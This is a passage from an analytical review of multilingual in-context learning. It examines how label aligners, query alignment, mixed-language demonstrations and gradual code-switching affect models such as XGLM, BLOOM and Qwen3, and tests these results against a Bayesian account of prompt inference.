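Naming the language did little, so most of the benefit came from the information about labels. Yet the wrong aligner, which swapped the label translations, beat no aligner in English, Spanish, French and Japanese. It kept 57 per cent of the right aligner's gain in Spanish and 19 per cent in Japanese. XGLM did not follow the swapped translations literally. If it had reversed all its answers, its Spanish score would have been about 0.17 instead of 0.787, assuming its errors were spread evenly over the two classes.

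Aligners were proposed partly to smooth the abrupt jump from English demonstrations to a query in another language. Tanwar and colleagues tested this effect by having another model, mT5, write a short phrase that connects the two without translating the labels. With English demonstrations, the phrase raised the Spanish score from 0.761 to 0.792 and the French score from 0.663 to 0.699, while the handwritten aligner raised them to 0.888 and 0.826. In these two languages, a smoother transition therefore seems to account for only a small part of the aligner's effect. In German, the phrase raised the score from 0.380 to 0.531, while the aligner lowered it to 0.355.

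### How a wrong translation can help a Bayesian

The wrong-aligner result resembles Min and colleagues' finding that random labels in demonstrations do little harm. A swapped aligner pairs the words incorrectly, but it still includes the right set of labels. If the model has a strong prior that "malo" means bad, one false sentence may not overturn it.

This explanation is incomplete, because Tanwar and colleagues compared only "malo" with "bueno", and making both words ten times as likely would not change any answer. The aligner has to change the ratio of their probabilities. It could do this by making the model less likely to treat the query as ordinary Spanish text, in which the next word has little to do with the verdict on the product.

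Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns probability 0.7 to a review being bad. If the task is labelling, "malo" has probability 0.7 and "bueno" 0.3. If the task is labelling with the meanings swapped, the two probabilities are reversed. If the text is ordinary prose, "malo" has probability 0.001 and "bueno" 0.01, regardless of the review. Averaging over the three concepts gives the following predictions.

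| Aligner | Posterior of labelling | Posterior of swapped labelling | Posterior of prose | "malo" | "bueno" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.351 | 0.155 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.311 | 0.195 |

Without an aligner, the model answers "bueno" because prose favours that word. Either aligner corrects the answer, but the wrong one leaves a smaller margin, so it would fail on more of the unclear reviews. The aligner for a third language could help too, since a sentence like "bad means this and good means that" suggests that translated labels will follow. A sentence that only names the language should do little, because it fits prose as well as it fits translated labels.

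The Bayesian account can therefore accommodate the ranking but did not predict it. Nothing in the account implies that the wrong aligner should beat the third-language one in Spanish but lose to it in English, French and Japanese. A simpler explanation also covers some of the results: mentioning "malo" and "bueno" once each may reduce the model's bias towards writing one of them. That would work with swapped translations too, but less well with words from a third language, unless they resemble the right ones as "mal" resembles "malo".

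The comparison between the right and wrong aligners is also flawed because word order could account for some of the difference. The right one ends with "bueno" and the wrong one with "malo", and Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favours labels near the end of the prompt. Writing "good means bueno and bad means malo" in half the prompts would have separated the effect of word order from that of meaning.

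### One label for almost every German and Mandarin review

With the aligner, German and Mandarin reviews both scored close to 0.333, as they would if the model gave every review the same label and the two classes were equally common. More generally, if a share p of the reviews has that label, its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p) and the other label's is zero, so

macro-F1 = p/(1 + p)

This equals 0.333 only when p is one half. It would be 0.375 if 60 per cent of the reviews had the label, and 0.286 if 40 per cent did.

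The reviews appear to be balanced. In *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) report selecting reviews so that each star rating makes up exactly 20 per cent of the corpus. Their two-class version counts one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, and drops three-star reviews, which leaves equal halves. CLS is also balanced, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews for each task, according to *Cross-lingual Distillation for Text Classification* (2017).

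Tanwar and colleagues give the size of the MARC test set as 40,000 reviews, but Keung and colleagues provide 5,000 per language, so it is unclear exactly which reviews XGLM classified. The scores still suggest that the classes were equal in size. With the aligner, Mandarin reviews scored exactly 0.333 for four of the five source languages and 0.345 for the fifth, Japanese. A model could also get 0.333 by being right a third of the time in each class, but that is unlikely to happen repeatedly. Tanwar and colleagues do not report how often XGLM chose each label, so we are inferring that it chose one far more often than the other.

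Tanwar and colleagues attribute the failure to the model being unable to align the labels of these two languages with those of the others. That does not explain why the aligner made Mandarin worse, because the score would have stayed the same if XGLM had only failed to use the aligner. Without an aligner, XGLM scored 0.678 on Mandarin reviews with Japanese demonstrations, so it could use the Mandarin labels to some extent.

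The right and wrong aligners also lowered the Mandarin score to almost the same value, whereas naming only the language raised it to 0.508. So the drop seems to come from mentioning the two Mandarin label words, however the sentence pairs them. Perhaps mentioning them made the model much more likely to output one than the other. If so, the calibration method of Zhao and colleagues might correct this.

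A lack of German training text is not a plausible cause. Cahyawijaya and colleagues report that German made up 3.5 per cent of XGLM's training data, slightly more than Spanish (3.25) or French (3.0). German labels also worked better on CLS, where English demonstrations without an aligner gave 0.682.

### English labels throughout, or target labels throughout

Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested XGLM and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7 billion weights, on 25 low-resource languages and 7 higher-resource ones. The tasks were sentiment in tweets for the seven higher-resource languages, sentiment for six languages of Indonesia, news topics for nine African languages, and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither) for ten languages of the Americas. The comparison of labels covers only 26 languages, because six of the ten languages of the Americas have no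 translated labels.

All the demonstrations were in English. There were three per prompt, chosen for their similarity to the query. The researchers compared three ways of labelling:

- English labels in the demonstrations and for the query
- target-language labels in both, so that an English tweet might have the label "positivo"
- English labels in the demonstrations and target labels for the query, with an aligner in between

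The table gives XGLM's F1, weighted by class size and averaged over the languages in each group.

| Languages and task | English labels throughout | Target labels throughout | Aligner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 higher-resource, tweets | 45.8 | 43.6 | 34.6 |
| 6 Indonesian, sentiment | 61.7 | 57.5 | 58.4 |
| 9 African, news topics | 56.8 | 37.4 | 27.4 |
| 4 American, entailment | 33.1 | 31.2 | 23.5 |

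English labels were best for 21 of the 26 languages. BLOOM gave the same ranking in every group, with the aligner last. On tweets, for example, BLOOM averaged 53.3 with English labels, 48.0 with target labels and 31.9 with the aligner.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues report that the aligner improved weighted F1 by about 5 points in 11.54 per cent of cases and lowered it by about 20 points in the rest. In their XGLM results, this percentage corresponds to 6 of 52 comparisons with English labels, and half of the 52 had no demonstrations in the prompt. The six gains are weak evidence for the aligner, because four came from the entailment task without demonstrations, where the scores with English labels were between 16.6 and 19.3. A model that always gives the same answer scores 16.7 on three equally common classes, so almost any change would have helped.

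The other two gains were for Nigerian Pidgin, whose topic labels are the same words as in English, so its aligner translates "business" as "business". With demonstrations in the prompt, the aligner in XGLM beat English labels only for Nigerian Pidgin, and in BLOOM it didn't beat them for any language.

The advantage of English labels is what we would expect under the Bayesian account, because the demonstrations and the query then share an output set. Using target labels throughout also keeps the output set constant, and it beats the aligner in three of the four groups for XGLM and all four for BLOOM. But it pairs English text with foreign labels, which is presumably rare in pretraining, and it requires the model to have learned the label words.

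### Why the second study is not a replication

Cahyawijaya and colleagues considered reusing the earlier datasets, but found that MARC and CLS were no longer available and left out HatEval because it covers only English and Spanish. Their tasks, languages, label words and number of classes therefore all differ from those of Tanwar and colleagues. A closer replication may now be possible, since *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) reports obtaining French and Japanese reviews from MARC through Hugging Face.

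The two studies also measure the aligner against different baselines. Tanwar and colleagues added it to a prompt whose labels already changed language. Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared it mainly with a prompt whose labels stayed in English, which changes both the language of the answer and the presence of the aligner. They did not test English demonstrations with target labels and no aligner, so their results cannot show whether the aligner itself did any harm. It may have reduced the damage from switching languages.

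The results still conflict after accounting for the difference in baselines. Tanwar and colleagues also tested source labels throughout, which the aligner beat by 0.34 in Spanish and French, 0.25 in Japanese and 0.15 in English. With the same model, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that the aligner lost to English labels by 15.7 points in Spanish and 4.8 in French.

These results also count against Cahyawijaya and colleagues' theoretical argument for why label alignment does worse. They argue that a perfect aligner only makes the model understand the target labels, so it can at best match an ordinary cross-lingual prompt. If the aligner fails, the model has to choose among labels it cannot interpret. This argument assumes that a model can answer at least as well with source labels as with target labels, which XGLM evidently could not do for Spanish product reviews.

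### Candidate explanations

One possible cause is the fixed text around the query. Tanwar and colleagues used Spanish field names, so in their source-label condition the model had to produce an English word after "Clasificación:". The Spanish field name makes a Spanish answer more likely and may have made source labels look worse than they are. Cahyawijaya and colleagues appear to have written their main prompts in English, since they describe changing the prompt language only in a separate experiment with Indonesian. English field names would make English labels more likely. The language of the one word before the answer could therefore largely determine whether the aligner does better or worse than source labels.

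Cahyawijaya and colleagues suspect that models represent the label words of low-resource languages poorly, and the African results fit this. Swahili was the only one of the nine African languages in XGLM's training data, and the aligner lowered its score by just 0.3 points compared with English labels. Scores in the other languages, excluding Nigerian Pidgin, fell by 38 points on average. In Amharic, XGLM with the aligner scored 10.19 whether or not it was given demonstrations. A model that gave every article the same topic would get this score if about a quarter of the articles had that topic, so the Mandarin collapse may have happened here as well.

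French, German and Spanish are among the best-represented languages in XGLM, so poor representation cannot explain the losses there. The label sets may help explain them. Tanwar and colleagues' review labels, "malo" and "bueno", look nothing like "bad" and "good". The tweets have a third class, and its label in German and Spanish is "neutral", as in English. A model that tends to repeat words from the demonstrations could therefore choose "neutral" far too often. The table shows how weighted F1 changes, with three demonstrations, from using English labels throughout to using the aligner.

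| Target language | Label for "neutral" | XGLM | BLOOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | neutral | −20.2 | −29.8 |
| Spanish | neutral | −15.7 | −34.4 |
| French | neutre | −4.8 | −20.2 |
| Italian | neutro | −2.7 | −23.9 |
| Portuguese | neutro | −7.1 | −5.8 |

In both models, the two languages that share the English word "neutral" lost the most. This pattern disappears without demonstrations. In XGLM, for instance, German then lost only 4.4 points, while Portuguese lost 16.0. We would expect this if the models were repeating the word from the demonstrations. But five languages are too few to establish this explanation, and BLOOM's large losses in French and Italian must have another cause. Counting how often each model answered "neutral" would test the explanation directly.

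Two other differences between the studies probably matter less. Cahyawijaya and colleagues chose demonstrations that resembled the query, but the aligner also helped Tanwar and colleagues when they did the same. Cahyawijaya and colleagues also used only English as the source language, but Tanwar and colleagues' aligner worked well with English demonstrations, raising the score on French from 0.663 to 0.826. The number of classes could matter more. An aligner for seven news topics has to translate seven words, and a bias towards any one of them can make the answer wrong. The entailment results are weak evidence either way, because English labels scored about 33 there, no better than guessing among three classes.

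The most useful experiment would compare three prompts on the same reviews with the same model: source labels, target labels without an aligner, and target labels with one. Researchers could repeat each with the field names in both languages, and report how often the model chose each label as well as its F1 score. Neither study did all of this. The safest conclusion is that an aligner can help a great deal when the answer has to be in the target language and the model knows the label words, but its effect is unpredictable enough that it is worth testing on labelled examples first.

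### Labels in newer models

Many researchers avoid the problem by never translating the labels. Winata, Madotto and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Language Models are Few-shot Multilingual Learners*, an early study of cross-lingual prompting. They showed models English requests paired with possible intents, such as "get_alarm", with each pair marked true or false. For a request in another language, they ran one prompt per intent and chose the intent for which the model was most confident of "true". The best model, with 6 billion weights, was 82 per cent accurate in Spanish, 79 per cent in German and 78 per cent in French, compared with about 15 per cent for random guessing. Cross-lingual prompting can therefore work well in these languages when the labels stay in English.

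This remains common practice. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, tested six newer models with 1 to 4 billion weights on seven tasks, with demonstrations in up to 18 languages. Apart from a set of arithmetic problems, every task used English words, letters or numbers as labels, whatever the language of the query, so the results don't show whether the aligner helps. They do raise doubts about choosing English demonstrations, since English was the worst source language in about 16 per cent of the experiments.

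*The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models* (2024) criticises English labels for making the purpose of a test imprecise. Asking a model to classify Spanish text with English words partly tests its knowledge of English. The paper discusses numbers, letters and symbols as more neutral alternatives. These would also remove the need for an aligner, but the model would lose any help it gets from the meaning of the label words.

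*How and Where to Translate?* (Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest newer test of translated labels. Five models had to identify the intent behind French and Hindi messages by copying one description from a list of candidates. Translating only the candidates lowered accuracy in Hindi for all five models, by 0.3 to 13.0 per cent of the original score. In French it lowered accuracy for three models, by up to 12.5 per cent, but raised it by about 7 per cent for two versions of BLOOMZ, a model tuned on tasks in many languages. The prompts had no demonstrations and no aligner, and they listed the answers in the target language. Writing in the target language can therefore lower accuracy even when the model doesn't have to translate anything itself.

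Instruction-tuned models may be less sensitive to such details. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) covered 56 languages and found that Llama 2-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were largely insensitive to the quality of the demonstrations. A carefully written template often eliminated the benefit of demonstrations. An aligner may add little if the model already follows a plain request to answer with "malo" or "bueno".

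The language of the prompt still affects performance, and the effect depends on the task. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, on sexism in Arabic comments. English prompts did better than Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons when the models had to choose a single label, but in only 13 of 40 when they had to predict how the annotators' judgements would divide. On that second task, the four models built for Arabic mostly did better with Arabic prompts. The study changed the language of the whole prompt, not just the labels, but its results suggest that the language that gives the best top label may not give the best probabilities.

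## Which other changes to a cross-lingual prompt help, and does the theory predict them?

A label aligner translates the labels but doesn't help the model read the query. Cahyawijaya and colleagues proposed query alignment, which keeps the labels in English and adds translated sentences that resemble the query. For an Igbo query, these take the form "In Igbo, [English sentence] means [Igbo sentence]". Software searches a collection of translated pairs for those whose Igbo half is closest to the query. The pairs need no labels, so they can come from any parallel text.

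Query alignment raised weighted F1 by about 10 points in 56.25 per cent of cases and lowered it by about 5 in the rest. Label alignment had helped in fewer than 12 per cent. The 56.25 per cent matches 36 of 64 comparisons, which would be all 32 languages with and without demonstrations. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 38 per cent of the time, so the number of gains is weak evidence that query alignment helps. The sizes of the gains and losses are better evidence, since they imply an average gain of about 3.4 points.

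Query alignment helped mainly with low-resource languages in prompts without demonstrations, where it improved XGLM's results but not BLOOM's. The improvement was marginal with English demonstrations, and results for higher-resource languages changed little either way.

This pattern is awkward for the idea that the translated sentences help the model understand the query. Suppose a model identifies a two-class task with probability q and otherwise guesses, and that it reads the query correctly with probability r (a misreading gives the wrong label). Then

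accuracy = q × r + (1 − q) × 0.5

If the translations raise r from 0.6 to 0.8, accuracy rises by 0.2 × q, which is 10 points when q is 0.5 and 18 points when demonstrations have raised q to 0.9. A Bayesian would therefore expect translations to help more once demonstrations have made the task clear. Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that they helped less, which suggests that the translations and demonstrations supply some of the same information, such as the subject matter of the texts.

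### The best case and the worst case

Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain the advantage of query alignment by comparing what happens when each method succeeds and when it fails.

| Method | If it succeeds | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query alignment | As good as demonstrations in the query's own language | An ordinary cross-lingual prompt |
| Label alignment | An ordinary cross-lingual prompt | A cross-lingual prompt with labels the model can't interpret |

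The argument is valid, because if the worst result for query alignment equals the best result for label alignment, query alignment must be at least as good on average, however often each succeeds. The premises are less secure, since XGLM's results on Spanish product reviews contradict the claim about label alignment's best case.

The claim that a failed query alignment does no harm is also wrong, because F1 fell in 43.75 per cent of cases. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge that the added text may act as noise, but they leave this out of the comparison by assuming that any noise affects both methods equally. They give no reason for this assumption, even though several translated sentences are usually much longer than a list of translated labels.

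The argument correctly predicts a small gain from query alignment when the prompt has English demonstrations. In experiments by Cahyawijaya and colleagues on low-resource languages, English demonstrations chosen for similarity to the query worked about as well as demonstrations in the query's own language. The best and worst cases for query alignment are therefore nearly the same, which leaves little room for improvement. But the argument doesn't cover prompts without demonstrations, where most of the gains occurred. Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend query alignment only for users who have neither a good translation system nor labelled examples.

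### One translated sentence in a barely known language

The gains can be much larger for languages that a model has barely been trained on. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, tested models on a seven-topic classification task in 20 such languages. Five of the languages, including Santali and N'Ko, use rare scripts. The models were instruction-tuned versions of DeepSeek, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 with 2 to 7 billion weights. Always choosing the most common topic would give 25 per cent accuracy.

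The prompt contained one unlabelled sentence in the target language with its English translation. The researchers chose the sentence by its word overlap with the query. In languages where accuracy had been below 30 per cent, adding the pair raised it by more than 22 points on average, and by 36 points for Santali with Llama 3.2. In the other languages the average gain was below 7 points, and accuracy on Kazakh fell by 10 points with two of the models. Randomly chosen sentences often made the results worse.

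A simpler explanation than learning the language is that the model classifies the English translation and ignores the query, which can work because a sentence that shares words with the query probably shares its topic. This would explain why random sentences do harm, since most of them have a different topic. If the model only learned vocabulary from the translations, a random pair should be useless but mostly harmless. Relying on the topic would also explain why adding more similar sentences did not reliably help, and why the gains were smaller on a reading test, where the model can't answer the question from the topic alone. Li and colleagues could have checked this by including the English translation without the original sentence.

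The Bayesian account allows both explanations. A text on the same topic is evidence about the query's label, as Mishra and colleagues found with labelled examples. Learning vocabulary from the prompt requires a more specific concept, namely a general rule for using translations given in the text.

A second experiment is better evidence that models have such a rule. Li and colleagues added an English translation of each word in the query, taken from an automatically built dictionary. This always helped DeepSeek and Gemma 2. It helped Llama 3.2 when the dictionary was good, but a poor dictionary could lower the model's accuracy. The dictionary covered only the query's own words, so the gains can't have come from the topic of a neighbouring sentence, and the models must have used the translations. But topic classification is an easy test, because one or two translated words may be enough to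 identify the topic. Word translations did not help on the reading test.

Li and colleagues also compared unlabelled translations with labelled demonstrations in the target language. The translations usually did better when a model's accuracy without help was below 45 per cent, and the demonstrations always did better above that. The Bayesian account does predict this change. If the model cannot tell one input from another, every pairing of input and label is equally likely under every concept, so the pairs provide no evidence about which concept applies.

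### Moving the aligner

Cahyawijaya and colleagues thought that placing the alignment text between the demonstrations and the query might hurt performance, so they compared that format with two others, placing the text before the demonstrations and putting it in a table with one column for each language. The table is the most consistent of the three formats. For higher-resource languages, more consistent formats gave slightly better results with both XGLM and BLOOM. For low-resource languages, there was no clear trend.

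The theory of Xie and colleagues allows for some effect of order. Moving the aligner away from the query removes one unusual jump just before the answer, so a small gain is about what the theory would suggest. But a simple bias towards recent text, which Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, would also favour having the demonstrations next to the query, so the test does not separate the two explanations.

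The table format is harder to interpret because it changes more than the layout. Each example must appear in both languages with a label, and where no such data exist, the user has to fill in labels that may be wrong.

The lack of a trend in low-resource languages is compatible with the theory. A consistent format helps the model identify the task, but this is of little use if the model cannot interpret the query.

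Order can have larger effects. When Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek one labelled N'Ko example with its translation, moving the task description from before the example to after it raised accuracy from 30 to 42 per cent. DeepSeek and Gemma 2 mostly did better with the examples first, while Llama 3.2 did slightly better with the description first. Both orders had the same content, so a theory based only on the prompt's content cannot explain why the models differ, but differences in their training data or networks could.

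### Demonstrations in several languages

Tu, Xue and Shi (2025), in *Blessing of Multilinguality*, changed the language of the demonstrations but not their content. They tested six open models and two from OpenAI on three tasks: school mathematics problems (MGSM), choosing the more plausible of two causes or effects (XCOPA), and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (XL-WiC). The six demonstrations in each prompt were all in English, all in the query's language, or in a random mixture of high-resource languages. The answers were numbers or "Yes" and "No", so there were no labels to align.

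For low-resource languages, demonstrations in a mixture of languages beat English ones in 18 of 24 comparisons. Demonstrations in the query's own language beat the mixture in 22 of 24. Llama 3.1's average accuracy on the mathematics problems was 57.1 per cent with English demonstrations, 66.0 with the mixture and 68.5 with the query's own language.

Tu and colleagues checked such differences with McNemar's test, which ignores the questions that both prompts get right or both get wrong. If b is the number that only the English prompt gets right and c the number that only the other prompt gets right, the test statistic is

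χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With 30 questions in the first group and 50 in the second, the test statistic is 19²/80, or about 4.5, which exceeds the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level. Llama 3.1's gains from the mixture were significant at the 0.1 per cent level on all three tasks.

A Bayesian can explain the gain by treating language as part of what the model infers. Suppose there are two kinds of document, equally likely at first. In one, the language almost never changes, with a probability of 0.01 at each new item. In the other, it changes half the time. Six English demonstrations followed by a Thai query contain five joins without a change and one with a change:

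constant language: 0.99⁵ × 0.01 = 0.0095

varying language: 0.5⁵ × 0.5 = 0.0156

The probability that the document has varying languages is then only 0.62. The model still gives considerable weight to documents in which a switch to Thai is unusual and the next text may not be an answer. If the language changes at every join, the document almost certainly has varying languages, and the model treats the Thai query as another item.

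### Foreign sentences with no bearing on the task

Tu and colleagues then separated the foreign language from the task. They kept the demonstrations in English and put an unrelated foreign-language sentence from Wikipedia before each one. To control for prompt length and distraction, they also tested unrelated English sentences.

By their count, sentences in a single foreign language (French, Japanese or Chinese) improved the average for low-resource languages in 44 of 54 comparisons, and 20 of these gains were significant. Sentences in a mixture of languages improved it in 16 of 18 comparisons, nine of them significantly. Also putting the demonstrations in several languages gave a further gain in 11 of 18 comparisons, but only five were significant.

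These sentences contain nothing about causes, word meanings or arithmetic, so an account in which the model infers only the task would predict that they have no effect. Individual models' results on XCOPA suggest where much of the gain comes from. The table gives accuracy on low-resource languages in per cent, and gains in percentage points.

| Model | Worst language, English demonstrations | Average, English demonstrations | Gain from mixed-language demonstrations | Gain from irrelevant foreign sentences |
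| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.0 | 26.5 | +22.2 | +10.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 46.2 | +16.2 | +12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.0 | 55.9 | +10.2 | +9.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.4 | 63.4 | −0.7 | – |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.8 | 62.3 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 50.6 | 62.3 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8 | 64.7 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

XCOPA has two options, so guessing would get about 50 per cent right. Aya got none of the 500 Quechua questions right, which is practically impossible for a model that picks one of the options. It must have been producing text that could not be scored as "1" or "2". Only the three models with scores far below chance gained much from foreign text. Llama 3's accuracy in Quechua rose from 7.6 to 46.4 per cent with mixed-language demonstrations, which is still no better than guessing.

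On this task, foreign text seems mainly to have made the models answer in the right format, rather than helping them understand Quechua or reason about causes. The language variable predicts this, because a model that assigns a high probability to a change of language will treat a Quechua question as one more item to answer. But a simpler explanation would work as well. For instance, a sudden change of script or language may make some models less likely to follow a format, and earlier foreign text may reduce that effect.

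The results on the other tasks are less clear. On the mathematics problems, where guessing plays no part, irrelevant sentences in several languages raised NeMo's accuracy from 60.7 to 64.9 per cent, a significant gain. Mixed-language demonstrations also raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on Spanish problems from 63.6 to 84.8 per cent. Its Spanish comprehension was presumably already good, so the gain more likely came from a change in how it answered.

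### Choosing one source language

If language is part of the concept, demonstrations in the query's own language should usually be best, because the prompt then doesn't switch languages. Philippy and colleagues found that the query's own language was the best source in only about 24 per cent of cases. Their seven tasks had between 7 and 18 source languages each, so a language chosen at random would be the best source about 9 per cent of the time. The query's own language therefore has a modest advantage. English was the worst source in 16 per cent of cases, nearly twice the rate expected by chance.

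All these prompts had four demonstrations. Philippy and colleagues chose that number because *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, the 2024 study of 56 languages, had found little benefit from more than two to four. The Bayesian account predicts an early plateau for familiar tasks, since a few examples are enough to identify them. We would also expect a plateau if the demonstrations only showed the answer format.

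Philippy and colleagues also report that languages in which the models do badly, such as Thai, Telugu and Bengali, make the best sources, while English, Spanish, German and Italian are among the weakest. Across languages, the correlation between performance as a source and as a target was −0.93. Much of this pattern could be an artefact of the scoring, because a language's source score leaves out the case where it is also the target.

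Suppose that the source language makes no difference, and a model always scores 90 in English, 50 in Thai and 40 in Bengali. English's score as a source is the average of Thai and Bengali, 45. Bengali's is the average of English and Thai, 70. Bengali looks like a much better source only because its average includes the easy English test and leaves out its own hard one. The correlation between a language's own test score and its score as a source is exactly −1 here.

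Philippy and colleagues also found that low-resource source languages scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than high-resource ones, and that languages in non-Latin scripts scored 0.11 higher than those in Latin script. If these averages leave out same-language pairs too, the scoring could account for much of both differences. With seven languages, a one-standard-deviation gap between two languages as targets would create an apparent gap of 1/6, or 0.17, between them as sources. With 18 languages, it would be 1/17, or 0.06. Testing their suggestion that unfamiliar languages force the model to concentrate on the task would require a comparison that uses the same targets for every source.

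Even without this problem, the theory would have trouble making a prediction. Demonstrations in Thai are harder for the model to process and so provide weaker evidence of the task. They may also make a switch to Bengali more probable to the model, if it associates Thai text in an English prompt with multilingual documents. These two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

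The script of the source language also matters when the model has to write whole sentences. Philippy and colleagues gave models demonstrations in one language, asked for an answer in another, and checked whether every line was in the requested language. Demonstrations in non-Latin scripts caused fewer answers in the wrong language than those in Latin script. The Bayesian account predicts that the language of the demonstrations will influence the language of the answer, but it doesn't predict an effect of script.

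### Changing language a few words at a time

Yoo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs*, avoid an abrupt switch by moving from one language to the other within each demonstration. Code-switching means mixing languages in a conversation or a sentence, as many bilingual people do. Each demonstration shows the same question five times, with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of it in English. An invented Spanish example would be:

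1. El perro duerme en la cocina.
2. El dog duerme en la cocina.
3. El dog duerme en la kitchen.
4. El dog sleeps en the kitchen.
5. The dog sleeps in the kitchen.

Yoo and colleagues built the demonstrations from five random questions and their English translations. GPT-5 wrote a half-English version of each question and then the full sequence, keeping the grammar of the original language until the last step. The prompt also told the model to translate each new question in the same gradual way, think in English and then answer.

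The main test was Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages. The demonstrations were in the target languages (French, Korean or Yoruba). The researchers also tested languages that did not appear in the prompt, including the low-resource languages Swahili and Telugu. The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy in per cent.

| Demonstrations | Instruction to translate | Target languages | Swahili and Telugu |
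| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| English | None | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Target language | None | 72.0 | 38.7 |
| Target language and English side by side | None | 72.7 | 41.4 |
| None | Into English in one step | 74.5 | 42.0 |
| Gradual, towards English | None | 74.2 | 45.7 |
| Gradual, away from English | Gradual, away from English | 75.0 | 45.2 |
| Gradual, towards English | Gradual, towards English | 76.8 | 46.0 |

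Yoo and colleagues emphasise gains over English demonstrations of 6.0 points in target languages and 4.8 in unseen ones, but the second figure covers only Swahili and Telugu. In the unseen languages with more training text, the gains were 1.3 points for Chinese and Spanish and 2.1 points for Indonesian and Turkish. Compared with a plain instruction to translate into English, the full method gained 2.3 points in the target languages and 4.0 in Swahili and Telugu.

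Much of the improvement in the target languages probably comes from the model writing out an English translation and then answering in English, which it does much better, and has little to do with inferring a concept. The plain instruction to translate already achieves this without any demonstrations. Classification from next-token probabilities doesn't let the model write out a translation before it answers.

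For Swahili and Telugu, gradual demonstrations alone produced nearly the whole gain, while an instruction alone produced little of it. The presence of a foreign language can't explain the gain, because ordinary demonstrations in French, Korean or Yoruba lowered accuracy to 38.7 per cent. This drop seems to conflict with Tu and colleagues' finding that demonstrations in Chinese alone beat English ones in 17 of 21 comparisons.

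Differences in answer format may explain the conflict. Yoo and colleagues report that fewer than 0.05 per cent of answers were in the wrong format with any of these prompts. If foreign text helps mainly by getting the model to answer in the right format, there was almost nothing for it to improve here.

The demonstrations seem to have shown a procedure, turning a question into English step by step, that also works for other languages. This fits the Bayesian account fairly well if the procedure is treated as the concept. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations up to about five and then levelled off, as it would once the model had identified the procedure. But the theory would not have predicted that gradual translation beats direct translation, because code-switched exam questions are presumably rare in pretraining text, and a complete question beside its translation should be the more familiar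 format.

The direction of the change is even harder to explain as evidence about language. Sequences that move towards English contain nearly the same words and the same mixture of languages as sequences that move away from it. Yet moving towards English was 1.8 points better in the target languages and 0.8 better in Swahili and Telugu. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to the model working best in English, which makes it useful to put the English question last. This explanation concerns the network's abilities, and the model's inference about the task could be identical in both cases.

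The method also helps a model that reasons at length before answering, but less. With Qwen3's thinking mode on, the gain over English demonstrations fell from 4.8 to 2.9 points in Swahili and Telugu. Yoo and colleagues found that the model often translated the question in its reasoning anyway, so the reasoning already provided some of the method's benefit. All these figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

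### Can a language variable explain too much?

The gains from irrelevant foreign sentences do not refute the Bayesian account, because the account has never required all evidence to concern the task. A concept also covers a document's format, and language can reasonably be part of that. With t for the task and ℓ for the pattern of languages, the prediction becomes

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | t, ℓ, prompt) × p(t, ℓ | prompt)

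An irrelevant French sentence can change the probability of ℓ even if it leaves that of t unchanged.

Someone could explain away every surprising result by adding a variable to the theory. Foreign sentences that help can be treated as evidence that languages vary, but if they had done harm, they could have been treated as evidence for a different kind of document, such as a language lesson. It is easy to do this for the demonstrations in Chinese alone. The example with six joins implies that they should be no better than English ones, since both involve a single switch before the query. But the instructions in these prompts were in English, so a defender can say that the Chinese demonstrations already revealed a mixture of languages. This is plausible, but nobody had to commit to it before seeing the result.

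A language variable is useful only if it also makes predictions about other experiments. One prediction is that irrelevant foreign sentences should add almost nothing when the demonstrations are already in several languages, because the model has already inferred that languages vary. Tu and colleagues' results on XCOPA are consistent with this. Adding the sentences to mixed-language demonstrations changed accuracy from 62.4 to 61.5 per cent for Llama 3 and from 66.1 to 66.2 for Llama 3.1. With English demonstrations, adding them had raised the two models' accuracy by 12.8 and 9.3 points. Aya's accuracy with mixed-language demonstrations fell from 48.7 to 45.9. This is modest support, since any explanation in which foreign text prepares the model for a change of language would predict the same.

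Irrelevant sentences in the query's language should also help more than those in other languages, because they make that language more probable. Tu and colleagues used only high-resource languages for these sentences, so they did not test this prediction for low-resource queries.

If foreign sentences only make the model expect that the language may change, they should raise the total probability of the valid answers without making the right one more likely relative to the others. This is the variable's riskiest prediction, and most of the XCOPA results fit it. Aya's results on word meanings may not, since irrelevant sentences in several languages raised its average from 57.8 to 62.2 per cent on a yes-or-no task where it was already above chance. This is not yet a counterexample, because the average could include many invalid answers in one language. Recording the total probability of the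 valid answers separately from the right answer's share of it would show whether the right answer gained on the others. If the share rose too, the model must have got something from the foreign text besides the expectation that the language may change.

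## Do models share concepts and answer distributions across languages?

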